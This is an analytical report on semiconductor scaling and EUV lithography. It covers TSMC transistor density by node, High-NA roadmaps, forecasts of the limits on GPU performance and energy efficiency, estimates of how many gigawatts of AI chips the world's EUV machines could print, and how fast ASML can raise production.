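Designers build logic from small ready-made circuits called standard cells, which they lay out in rows. The gate pitch and the cell height determine how many transistors fit in a given area. The gate pitch is the distance along the row from one transistor's gate (the electrode that turns it on and off) to the next. The cell height depends partly on the metal pitch, the spacing of the finest wires.

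TSMC did not publish these dimensions for its 5 nm process, so Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* measured them from microscope images of an Apple processor. In the mix of cells that the industry uses for comparisons, an average of 1.47 transistors fit into a space one gate pitch wide and one cell high:

**transistors per unit area = 1.47 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)**

A gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm give a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre. The industry had assumed 171 million, based on TSMC's marketing. The 3 nm figures below come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) and describe N3E, the main version of that process.

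| | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm | 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Gate pitch, nm | 57 | 51 | 48 | not published |
| Metal pitch, nm | 40 | 28 | 23 | not published |
| Cell height, nm | 240 | 210 | 143 | not published |
| Million logic transistors per mm² | 91 | 138 | 216 | up to 260 |
| Gain on previous generation | – | 1.52x | 1.57x | up to 1.2x |

Transistor density rose 2.4-fold from the 7 nm node to the 3 nm node. It would have risen 5.4-fold if every dimension had shrunk in proportion to the node names. Some of the gain came from better layout. Cells at 7 nm needed two unused gates between neighbours, while cells at 5 nm need only one, which raised density by 1.19x. Smaller dimensions contributed a further 1.28x between 7 nm and 5 nm.

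The gate pitch has shrunk least, by 16% over two generations. A standard EUV machine can print lines at a pitch of 26 nm, but gates are 48 nm apart because each 48 nm has to hold a gate, insulating spacers on both sides and a metal contact. A shorter gate leaks more current, a thinner spacer is harder to make reliably, and a narrower contact has more resistance. Cost matters too. TSMC's first 3 nm process had a gate pitch of 45 nm and, by WikiChip Fuse's estimate, 25 EUV layers. TSMC relaxed the pitch to 48 nm for N3E, which needs about 19.

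TSMC has published relative gains for its 2 nm process but no pitches, as Jones (2025) noted in *IEDM 2025*. Logic is up to 20% denser than on N3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's process and 238 million for Intel's rival 18A. TechInsights probably got such a high figure for TSMC by counting a shorter type of cell. N3E's shortest cells, 117 nm high, would hold about 262 million transistors per square millimetre, and 20% more than that is 315 million.

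Whole chips gain less density than logic does because they also contain memory and analogue circuits. TSMC's standard comparison assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue, and such a chip is 1.15x as dense at 2 nm as at N3E. Only logic became denser between 5 nm and N3E, so the same mix would have become about 1.22x as dense. The slowdown therefore began a generation earlier for whole chips than for logic. TSMC's SRAM now holds about 38 megabits per square millimetre, up from 25 at 7 nm. That is a 1.5x increase over three generations, compared with up to 2.9x for logic.

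### Raising density without finer printing

Changing the structure of a transistor can save space. A transistor's gate controls the current in a channel of silicon. If the channel is very short, a gate on one side cannot shut off the current completely. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* gives this as the reason the company switched in 2014 from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three sides of it.

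TSMC's 2 nm process replaces the fin with a stack of thin silicon sheets that the gate surrounds completely, a design called gate-all-around. The stacked sheets carry more current without taking up more of the wafer. Designers can also choose the width of the sheets, whereas with fins they can only change the number. So far the main benefit has been efficiency, with TSMC's 2 nm chips using 25–30% less power than N3E chips at the same speed.

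A second change, backside power delivery, moves the wires that deliver power to the back of the wafer. These wires normally share the layers above the transistors with the wires that carry signals, so moving them leaves more room for signals and, according to TSMC, reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. Intel introduced it first, on 18A. TSMC expects it to make its A16 process 7–10% denser than an improved version of 2 nm and to cut power use by 15–20%. Jones hears that customers who make high-performance processors want it, while makers of phone chips object to the cost.

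The largest potential gain comes from stacking transistors. Logic circuits use two complementary types, which manufacturers currently place side by side. A CFET (complementary field-effect transistor) puts one type on top of the other, which essentially doubles the number of transistors in the same area, according to Semiconductor Digest. Circuits would shrink by less than half, though, because every transistor still needs its own connections. The lowest layers of wiring are the biggest obstacle to smaller cells, according to Angstronomics.

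None of these changes requires finer lines, but they do not reduce the need for lithography machines. ASML (2026) reports that TSMC expects more layers to need High-NA EUV over time, mainly because the transistors for AI chips are becoming more complex.

### Roadmaps into the 2030s

Chipmakers have started naming nodes in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A14 follows 2 nm and stands for "1.4 nm". The dates below are the companies' plans, except for the last row and the date for A7, which are ASML's expectations.

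| Year | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2027 | TSMC starts A16, with backside power; Intel begins trial production of 14A, using High-NA for the most critical layers |
| 2028 | TSMC starts A14, with over 20% more logic density than 2 nm; Samsung uses High-NA for memory |
| 2029 | TSMC starts A13, which shrinks A14 designs by 6%, and A12, which adds backside power |
| 2030 | TSMC starts using High-NA in volume production |
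| 2031 | Pilot line for larger High-NA masks |
| 2033 | Larger masks ready for production; A7 node |
| 2035–2039 | Chipmakers need optics with a higher NA than 0.55 |

Intel is ahead in adopting High-NA. In July 2026 it was already using the machines in volume production to print certain layers of some of its 18A Panther Lake processors, with yields as good as on standard EUV (ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026)). Intel can print those layers on either kind of machine. Its 14A process will be the first to depend on High-NA.

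Samsung and TSMC announced their plans on 8 September. Samsung's 2028 date is for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, not processors (ASML, 2026). TSMC's commitment matters more for AI chips, and van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, called it a major shift after the company had spent years playing the technology down. TSMC will still make A12 and A13 on standard EUV. It had good reason to wait, since a High-NA machine costs about $400 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that two exposures on a standard machine might cost less than one on High-NA, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

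TSMC and ASML also want to replace the industry's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones. High-NA optics halve the exposure area, and the larger masks would restore it. Until 2033, TSMC will have to use High-NA with 6-inch masks.

The research centre imec tests such steps before chipmakers adopt them. Its *High NA EUV lithography* reports that in 2024 it printed lines at a pitch of 16 nm in a single High-NA exposure. This matches the resolution ASML promised and is about 30% finer than the pitch of N3E's tightest wires. Imec plans to have its own production-grade High-NA machine qualified by the end of 2026 for work on processes beyond 2 nm.

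ASML's proposed next step, Hyper-NA, would have an NA of at least 0.75. By the Rayleigh formula, this would lower the single-exposure limit from 6 nm to 4.5 nm. Depth of focus would fall from about 22 nm to 12 nm, and light arriving at such steep angles reduces the image's contrast unless the machine filters out part of that light. Electrons in the resist also blur the pattern by about 2 nm, regardless of the optics. ASML's Jos Benschop told a 2026 conference that chipmakers would probably need Hyper-NA by the second half of the 2030s (Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*). ASML has not committed to building it. Its chief executive has said that Hyper-NA is "in our back pocket" until customers need it and the business case makes sense (van Gerven, 2025, in *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics*).

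ASML therefore sees a way to keep shrinking transistors for roughly 10 to 15 years, using High-NA for about the next ten and possibly Hyper-NA after that. Kuan-Cheng Hsu, a marketing manager at the company, expects Moore's law to last another 15 years, according to DQIndia's *ASML*. But Hsu also said that generative AI is pushing chipmakers to improve far faster than Moore's law, a pace that finer printing alone cannot deliver. ASML has also started selling a machine for advanced packaging.

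ASML benefits when customers believe in continued shrinking, and its density forecasts have been poor. Patel (2022), in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, pointed out that ASML was showing investors a density of about 300 million transistors per square millimetre for 3 nm, when the likely figure was about 200 million. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, was much more cautious in 2022, projecting that basic dimensions would level off around 2028 and that gate pitch would still be 38 nm in 2037.

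### A forecast of when GPUs would stop improving

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when transistor limits would end progress in GPUs. They analysed 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two variables, the process size in nanometres and the number of cores (small arithmetic units), explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of their speed. The researchers then extended the trend in each variable until it reached a limit.

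Each simulation drew its limit on process size at random from a range lying mostly between 0.7 nm, little more than the width of a silicon atom, and 3 nm. Once transistors reached that limit, a chip of the same size could gain cores only by using fewer transistors per core. The minimum was based on past GPUs, none of which had used fewer than 600,000 transistors per core. Across 1,000 simulations, the median year in which transistors stopped shrinking was about 2030, and the median for cores to stop increasing in number was about 2033. Speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

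The weak point is using node names to measure size. The median limit in the simulations was 1.5 nm, and TSMC's A14 node will pass it in name in 2028. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu checked that names had historically tracked a transistor's smallest dimension, such as the width of its fin. But density depends on the spacing between transistors, and N3E's gates are still 48 nm apart.

The forecast's ceiling also applies to 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores. Nvidia's specification sheet lists the H100 at 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s on that measure, so the H100, released in the year of the forecast, was already close to the bottom of the range. Rubin reaches 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> on 16-bit numbers with Tensor Cores, four times the top of the range. It also has two dies, while the forecast assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size. The estimate is of little use for judging the limits of AI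 chips, because it left out the changes that produced most of their recent gains.

### How much more efficient chips could become

Energy gives a more fundamental limit, since a chip that can't get rid of its heat can't use more transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many FLOP per joule CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, could ever deliver. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, to make the limit as generous as possible, and counted two costs: switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Leakage turned out to be negligible. If each FLOP switches *N* transistors and charges one wire for each, then

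**energy per FLOP = N × (Q + C × L × V<sup>2</sup>)**

The researchers chose a range for each quantity:

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Today |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, transistors switched per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | – |
| *Q*, energy per switch, joules | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> | – |
| *C*, wire capacitance, picofarads per cm | 0.2 to 2 | 2 |
| *L*, wire length per transistor, nm | 12.5 to 190 | about 240 |
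| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | about 0.7 |

The low end of *N* corresponds to a bare multiplier in which a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, and the high end allows for control circuits. At the midpoint of every range, switching and wires each use roughly 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules.

Sampling from all the ranges gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the central estimate at 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate excludes optical and analogue computing, as well as designs that recover the energy of each switch instead of losing it as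 heat.

Nvidia's B200, released a year later, performs about 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit FLOP per joule, 1.8 times as many as the H100. This leaves room for about a 115-fold improvement. The remaining gap is larger for 4-bit numbers, about 470-fold, because the B200 processes them only four times as fast as 16-bit numbers, rather than 16 times.

If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, as in the older trend that Ho and colleagues cite, GPUs would use up the remaining 115-fold gain in the early 2040s. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data imply faster progress. In their data, 16-bit speed grew much faster than power use, which doubled only every 15 years, so efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years. At that pace GPUs would reach the limit around 2035, though part of the trend came from the one-off switch to 16-bit arithmetic.

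Much of the remaining gain does not depend on shrinking. Ho and colleagues derived their longest wire length, 190 nm, from the industry forecast of a 38 nm gate pitch. Using that length in the midpoint case, with everything else unchanged, raises the energy per FLOP about 2.5-fold and would lower the limit from 207 to roughly 80 times the H100's efficiency. Most of that 80-fold gain would have to come from lower voltage and fewer switches per operation. Chipmakers have struggled for 20 years to cut voltage, and some researchers cited in the paper think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, about twice the midpoint value.

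### What an end to shrinking would cost

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's fitted equation suggests that smaller process sizes directly added about 6% a year to GPU speed. This is a minimum, because extra cores added 27% a year and many of them had room on the chip only because transistors had shrunk. Process size and core count changed together, so the equation cannot reliably separate their effects.

Recent chips give a better estimate. 16-bit speed rose fourfold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, or 1.41x a year, the same rate as in the chips used for the largest training runs since 2018. Transistors per square millimetre rose 2.1-fold, or 1.21x a year. Some of that rise probably came from denser cells and layouts, since TSMC's logic density rose only 1.57-fold between the 5 nm and 3 nm processes, or 1.12x a year. Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's earlier gains implied a similar range, 1.1x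 to 1.2x a year.

If shrinking had stopped in 2022, FLOP/s per chip would have grown by about 1.17x to 1.26x a year instead of 1.41x. Much of the remaining growth came from adding a second die. With everything else unchanged, training compute for the largest models would have grown 3.5x to 3.8x a year instead of 4.2x, doubling about every six and a half months instead of just under six.

If transistors stopped shrinking in the late 2020s, less growth would be lost, because TSMC already plans for density gains to slow to about 7% a year. Chips limited by heat could lose more growth than this if efficiency also stopped improving. TSMC says its A14 process will use up to 30% less power than its 2 nm process at the same speed, equivalent to about 13% more computing per watt each year. But part of that gain comes from better transistor and cell design, which could keep improving after the dimensions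 stopped shrinking.

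## How many AI chips can the world's EUV machines print?

By 2030 there could be about 700 EUV machines, enough to print the chips for roughly 200 gigawatts (GW) of new AI data centres a year, or about 80 million of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Patel made this estimate in March 2026, assuming that the machines print only AI hardware and never get faster. Correcting both assumptions gives a ceiling nearer 100 GW a year, but a machine's actual output is uncertain enough that the ceiling could be much higher or lower.

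### Patel's calculation

Patel counts AI chips in gigawatts of data centre capacity. Nvidia puts each Rubin chip at 2,500 watts, so one gigawatt runs about 400,000 of them. Patel starts with the wafers needed to make those chips, then counts how many times each wafer goes through an EUV machine.

| Wafers for 1 GW of Rubin | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
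| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 10 to 14 | under 0.1 million |
| DRAM (memory) | 170,000 | about 5 | about 0.8 million |
| All | 231,000 | – | 2 million |

Patel gave the wafer numbers, the figure of 20 exposures and the total. The range for 5 nm comes from an unsigned analysis, Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* (2026). The memory figure is the amount needed to reach Patel's total.

An EUV machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year. Printing the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre therefore takes 3.4 machines a full year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Together the machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre.

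Patel put the number of machines in early 2026 at 250 to 300. Adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a gradual rise to 100 a year gives about 700 by the end of 2030. The general formula is

**GW per year = machines × exposures per machine × share used for AI ÷ exposures per GW**

With these inputs, the calculation gives 207 GW, or 200 GW with the rounding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that.

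Readers can check the number of machines, their rated speed and the number of EUV layers on a 3 nm wafer against other sources. The figures for wafers per gigawatt and memory exposures, and the rate of 75 wafers an hour, are based on data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. Patel did not explain in the interview how the firm derived these figures.

### Why factories print fewer wafers than the rated speed

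The figure of 75 wafers an hour is far below the rated speeds of ASML's machines. ASML's *Strategic report* (2026) rates the current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, and the previous one, the NXE:3600D, at 160.

One reason for the gap is the dose of light. ASML rates the NXE:3800E's throughput at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and a higher dose slows the machine. According to ASML, an older model, the NXE:3400C, exposes 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 and 135 at a dose of 30, or one wafer every 21.2 and 26.7 seconds. Each 10 millijoules therefore takes about 5.5 seconds. At a dose of 20, exposure takes about 11 seconds, leaving about 10 seconds per wafer for loading, aligning and moving. Patel had heard in 2022 that Samsung used a dose of 60 in production. At that dose, the NXE:3400C would need about 43 seconds per wafer and expose only about 83 an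 hour.

A higher dose alone can't explain a rate of 75 wafers an hour on the newest machines. Doubling the dose at most doubles the time per wafer, so an NXE:3800E should still process at least 110 wafers an hour at a dose of 60.

The rating also assumes a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma. In a factory, tin builds up on it and dims the light. According to a forum post on SemiWiki, cleaning takes a few days every couple of weeks, and masks need cleaning after every 10,000 wafers. In 2019, ASML hoped to cut the time for swapping a collector from just over a day to less than eight hours, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). Many factories also protect the mask from dust with a pellicle, a thin membrane that can absorb up to a tenth of the light on the way in and again on the way out.

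Machines also stop for repairs and upgrades. Average uptime was about 75% in ASML's figures from around 2019, or 85% for customers who put off upgrades (AnandTech, *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*). Patel's 90% is plausible for mature machines today. High-NA models had reached 84% by July 2026, and ASML was aiming for 90% by the end of the year (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

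### What machines have printed in practice

*EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), shows that the cumulative number of wafers exposed by EUV machines rose from 59 million to 111 million during 2022, while the cumulative number of machines shipped rose from 127 to 181. This works out at about 340,000 exposures per machine that year, or 39 for every hour of the year. Patel assumes 67.5 per hour after allowing for downtime.

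Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, did a similar calculation by quarter and found 904 wafers a day per machine at the end of 2022. One explanation Chen considered, that ASML counts each wafer once however many EUV layers it has, does not fit because a busy machine would then appear to process only about eight wafers an hour. Either machines stood idle more than 60% of the time or they ran far below their rated speed, perhaps because of very high doses, and we cannot tell which from the data.

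The 2022 average is a poor guide to 2030 for several reasons. It counts machines from the day they ship, but installation and testing take four to six months, according to Live in the Future. Allowing five months raises the average to about 46 wafers an hour. Some machines do research rather than production, and others may have had too little work. Output fell further in early 2023, to about 780 wafers a day, during a slump in the memory market. Chipmakers short of capacity would have a strong reason to keep their machines busy.

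Well-used machines did much better than the average. According to Maas and colleagues, 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers each in 2022, compared with 15 in 2021 and one in 2020. The best machine averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week, or 121 an hour, on a model rated at 160. By its own estimate, TSMC had about half of the world's EUV machines but had produced about 60% of the wafers (Cutress 2020, *TSMC*), which would make its machines about 1.5 times as productive as everyone else's.

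ASML's planning figure is close to Patel's. In 2018 the company estimated that one machine could print one layer on 45,000 wafers a month, according to Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026). That is 540,000 exposures a year, 9% below Patel's 590,000, and machines have become faster since. So 75 an hour is well above the average machine's rate in 2022 but well below what a new one can do.

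### How much faster machines would add

Patel said in the interview that he was ignoring throughput improvements for simplicity, though he noted that EUV machines had more than doubled in capability since the first production models. The omission matters because about 430 of the 700 machines would be delivered between 2026 and 2030.

If 75 wafers an hour is right for the machines delivered before 2026, and later ones are faster by the ratio of 220 to 160, the average machine would print 23% more than Patel assumes. That would raise the ceiling from about 210 GW to 250 GW. Upgrading all the older machines to match would raise it to 280 GW. Speed gains of that size are possible, since Live in the Future puts the gain from refitting an NXE:3600D at 30–40%. ASML's finance chief described interest in upgrades as "quite high", according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

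Counting machines understates the growth in EUV capacity. In mid-2025, ASML (2025) expected its customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity that year than in 2024 with about the same number of machines. A brighter light source, planned for around 2030, would add still more capacity.

At the rated speed of 220 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, 700 machines could support about 610 GW a year. There is no evidence that factories can get close to this. Even the record week in 2022 reached only about three-quarters of the machine's rated speed.

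### How many exposures a gigawatt needs

The figure of 20 EUV layers for a 3 nm wafer is well supported. WikiChip Fuse estimated about 19 for N3E and 25 for its predecessor, and TSMC's 2 nm process probably needs 20 to 22, according to Live in the Future. Using 25 layers instead of 20 would lower the ceiling only to about 180 GW, because logic accounts for just over half of the exposures.

High-NA machines could reduce the count by replacing multi-patterning. Malik reports that Intel has cut some layers from three exposures to one. High-NA machines reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, or about 27 seconds for one exposure of a wafer. An NXE:3800E at its rated speed takes 49 seconds for three exposures. But for a layer that the NXE:3800E can print in one exposure, High-NA is slower, taking 27 seconds instead of 16.

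The 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt are harder to check. The 400,000 Rubins in a gigawatt contain 800,000 large dies. If a wafer yields about 30 good dies, as Live in the Future estimates for Nvidia's previous generation, the Rubins need about 27,000 wafers. The other 28,000 would have to supply the rest of the system. Patel says that most of Nvidia's central processors, switches and networking chips are moving to 3 nm too, but it would be surprising if they used as much silicon as the Rubins. Poor early yields could also account for some of the 28,000. If 40,000 wafers were enough for a gigawatt, the ceiling would rise to about 240 GW.

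Greater use of EUV in memory would lower the ceiling instead. Patel's total implies about five EUV exposures per DRAM wafer, but ASML says memory makers are adding EUV layers on their current and future processes. At eight exposures per wafer, memory would need more machine time than logic, the total for a gigawatt would rise to about 2.5 million exposures, and the ceiling would fall to 160 GW.

The memory maker SK Hynix has already ordered about $8 billion of EUV machines for delivery by the end of 2027, the largest order ever disclosed, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026). At $300–400 million each, that would be 20 to 27 machines, about a sixth of what Patel expects ASML to make in 2026 and 2027.

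### How many machines there are, and who uses them

ASML had probably shipped a little over 300 EUV machines by early 2026. It had shipped 190 by March 2023, according to Maas and colleagues, and it shipped 48 in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). Shipments in 2024 were similar to those in 2025, and the total also includes machines shipped in the rest of 2023. Patel's figure of 250 to 300 may leave out machines in research centres. ASML says about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so few EUV machines have been scrapped.

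Not all 700 machines would be working in 2030. About 100 would arrive during that year, and each would need months of installation. The working fleet would therefore be equivalent to about 610 machines, which lowers the ceiling to 180 GW. Patel's 200 GW is a better estimate for 2031 than for 2030, unless ASML builds machines faster than he expected.

The answer depends most on the assumption that AI gets every exposure, which Patel acknowledges is unrealistic. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026). Most of the other advanced logic dies went into products such as phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

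The ceiling would be only 25 GW if AI's share stayed at 12%, but the share is rising quickly. Patel says that Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer, and his interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would take more than 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. Patel concludes that there is almost no capacity left to take from phones and PCs. The 12% figure suggests that there was plenty in 2025, at least across all advanced processes. Both could be true if AI takes over 3 nm production while other products stay on the 5 nm and 7 nm lines. Using those older lines for AI would mean designing chips for them or converting the factories.

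### The ceilings compared

Each row in the first part of this table changes one of Patel's inputs. The last three rows change several at once.

| Case | Machines | Exposures per machine per year | Exposures per GW | Share for AI | GW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's inputs | 700 | 590,000 | 2.0 million | 100% | 210 |
| Only machines working in 2030 | 610 | 590,000 | 2.0 million | 100% | 180 |
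| Output per machine as in 2022 | 700 | 340,000 | 2.0 million | 100% | 120 |
| Faster new machines | 700 | 730,000 | 2.0 million | 100% | 250 |
| Older machines upgraded too | 700 | 810,000 | 2.0 million | 100% | 280 |
| Full rated speed | 700 | 1,730,000 | 2.0 million | 100% | 610 |
| 25 EUV layers on 3 nm wafers | 700 | 590,000 | 2.3 million | 100% | 180 |
| Eight EUV layers on memory | 700 | 590,000 | 2.5 million | 100% | 160 |
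| Half left for other products | 700 | 590,000 | 2.0 million | 50% | 100 |
| Low combination | 610 | 340,000 | 2.5 million | 50% | 40 |
| Middle combination | 610 | 720,000 | 2.0 million | 50% | 110 |
| High combination | 700 | 810,000 | 2.0 million | 75% | 210 |

The middle combination accounts for faster new machines but leaves half of all exposures to other products, which gives 110 GW, or about 44 million Rubins a year. The high combination happens to match Patel's figure because the gain from faster machines offsets the quarter of capacity that goes elsewhere. Throughput is the least certain input. Raising it from the 2022 average to the full rated speed increases the ceiling fivefold, while adding EUV layers to either the logic or the memory wafers lowers the ceiling by no more than about a quarter.

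Independent estimates are scarce. In *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*, written for the energy research firm Enverus, Kearl also calls EUV deliveries the main constraint on AI computing power but gives no ceiling. The website Live in the Future estimates 392 million exposures a year, assuming that the 280 machines available in 2026 each expose 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year. At Patel's 2 million exposures per gigawatt, that would already be enough for almost 200 GW. But the estimate is four times what those machines would print at the 2022 average rate, and it relies on rated speeds that factories do not reach.

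Wafer production gives another check on the 200 GW figure. At Patel's numbers, 200 GW would require chipmakers to process about 920,000 3 nm wafers and 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month. Patel notes that no company yet makes a million wafers a month on any one process. With the 5 nm wafers, the total is about 3.9 million a month. ASML expects the world's factories to increase their monthly capacity by 780,000 wafers each year until 2030, counting chips of every kind. Supplying 200 GW would take five years of those additions, unless chipmakers switched much of their existing production to AI.

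## How fast can the supply of EUV machines grow?

ASML plans to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, two and a half times as many as in 2025. Because old machines stay in use and new ones are faster, the number of wafers that the world's EUV machines can expose would grow by about a third each year. ASML expects its customers to want more than that.

### Shipments so far

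ASML's annual output of EUV machines tripled between 2018 and 2022, then stopped growing. The company shipped 18 machines in 2018 and 26 in 2019 (AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production*), sold 31 in 2020 and 42 in 2021 (The Asia Business Daily's *'Super Eul' ASML Sold 42 EUV Machines Last Year*), and shipped 54 in 2022. It sold nine fewer in 2024 than in 2023 (heise online), and the 48 it shipped in 2025 were still fewer than in 2022.

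ASML's current plans cover standard machines but not High-NA ones. It shipped 44 standard machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Increasing shipments from 44 to 110 in three years would require growth of 36% a year, slightly faster than the 32% a year from 2018 to 2022. ASML would have to raise its annual output by 22 machines each year, compared with nine in the earlier period.

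ASML has sometimes delivered fewer EUV machines than it planned. It aimed for 20 in 2018, 30 in 2019 and 35 in 2020, and fell short by 10–13% each time. AnandTech reports that supply problems delayed some of the 2019 machines. In 2022 ASML delivered 54 machines, just short of the roughly 55 that Counterpoint Research says it had told investors to expect.

Chipmakers also need more DUV machines. ASML (2026) plans to make about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027. As with EUV, it is looking into another 30% increase for 2028.

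### From April to October 2026

ASML raised its production plans during 2026, but its customers' demand grew faster. The table shows how many standard EUV machines ASML expected to make, and Patel's March forecast, which may include High-NA machines.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | 70 | 80 | – | just over 100 |
| ASML, April | at least 60 | at least 80 | – | – |
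| ASML, July | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 | – |
| ASML, October | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, perhaps a dozen more | – |

In its April results, ASML (2026) said the figure for 2027 depended on customers' demand. A week later its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means" (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). He was less definite at a conference in Antwerp in June. He asked whether ASML would be the bottleneck and answered that "there is a bottleneck", because nobody had ever built capacity at this scale and speed (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*).

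The larger plan in July reassured investors for a while, and one analyst welcomed "easing lithography constraints" (Sterling and Vifflin's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026)). But customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027. On 14 October, Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026)). In a video interview the same day, he said that chipmakers also expected to be short of chips until at least 2028 and were speeding up their plans for new factories (ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)).

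ASML has not said how large the shortfall will be. TSMC, its top customer, said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, according to Khaleej Times. More of the pressure on supply may come from memory makers. In July, ASML (2026) expected its 2026 revenue from memory makers to grow by 75%, and its revenue from makers of advanced processors to grow by about 25%.

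Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk is planning in Texas, could add to the demand. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the expansion plans allowed for Terafab, but in October he was "still kicking the tyres" on how much it would buy, according to NDTV Profit.

### Why output rises slowly

An EUV machine has four main parts: the light source, the optics, and the two moving tables, called stages, that carry the mask and the wafer. According to Patel, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the source in San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Each part has a long chain of suppliers.

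The stages have to be fast and precise. As the machine exposes each rectangle of the wafer, the mask and wafer move in opposite directions, with accelerations that Patel puts at about nine times gravity. Errors in different parts add up, so to align layers to within about 3 nm, most parts have to be accurate to less than 1 nm.

ZEISS makes the optics. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors, so 60 machines need about 1,100 mirrors and 110 would need about 2,000. He calls the work artisanal because these are small numbers for a factory and any flaw in a mirror's coating or curve can spoil it. The workers are highly specialised, and companies can't train more of them quickly.

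Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in March 2022 that ZEISS would need permits, new clean rooms (dust-free production halls), equipment and workers before it could start making more optics. Each additional optic takes more than 12 months to make, The Hamden Journal reported. At the time, ASML had about 700 suppliers for its products and considered 200 of them critical. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists a total of 5,100 suppliers of all kinds.

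After assembling and testing a machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles and retests it. For a High-NA machine, this takes 250 crates, 250 engineers and six months on site, according to Intel figures reported by Tom's Hardware. ASML's most advanced machines take more than a year from order to delivery (Jacob).

ASML has started building a second campus in the Netherlands, but the first phase will not be finished until 2029. On its July call with analysts, ASML (2026) said that it could achieve the increases for 2027 and 2028 in its existing buildings, without new clean rooms. Some of the room for growth comes from an expansion that ASML prepared after the Covid-era chip shortage, according to van Gerven. ASML is also trying to shorten the time each machine spends in the clean room. If the clean rooms are full, then

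**machines per year = assembly bays ÷ years each machine spends in a bay**

To make 30% more machines in the same space, ASML would have to cut that time by 23%. A second 30% increase would bring the total cut to 41%, unless ASML also found more space.

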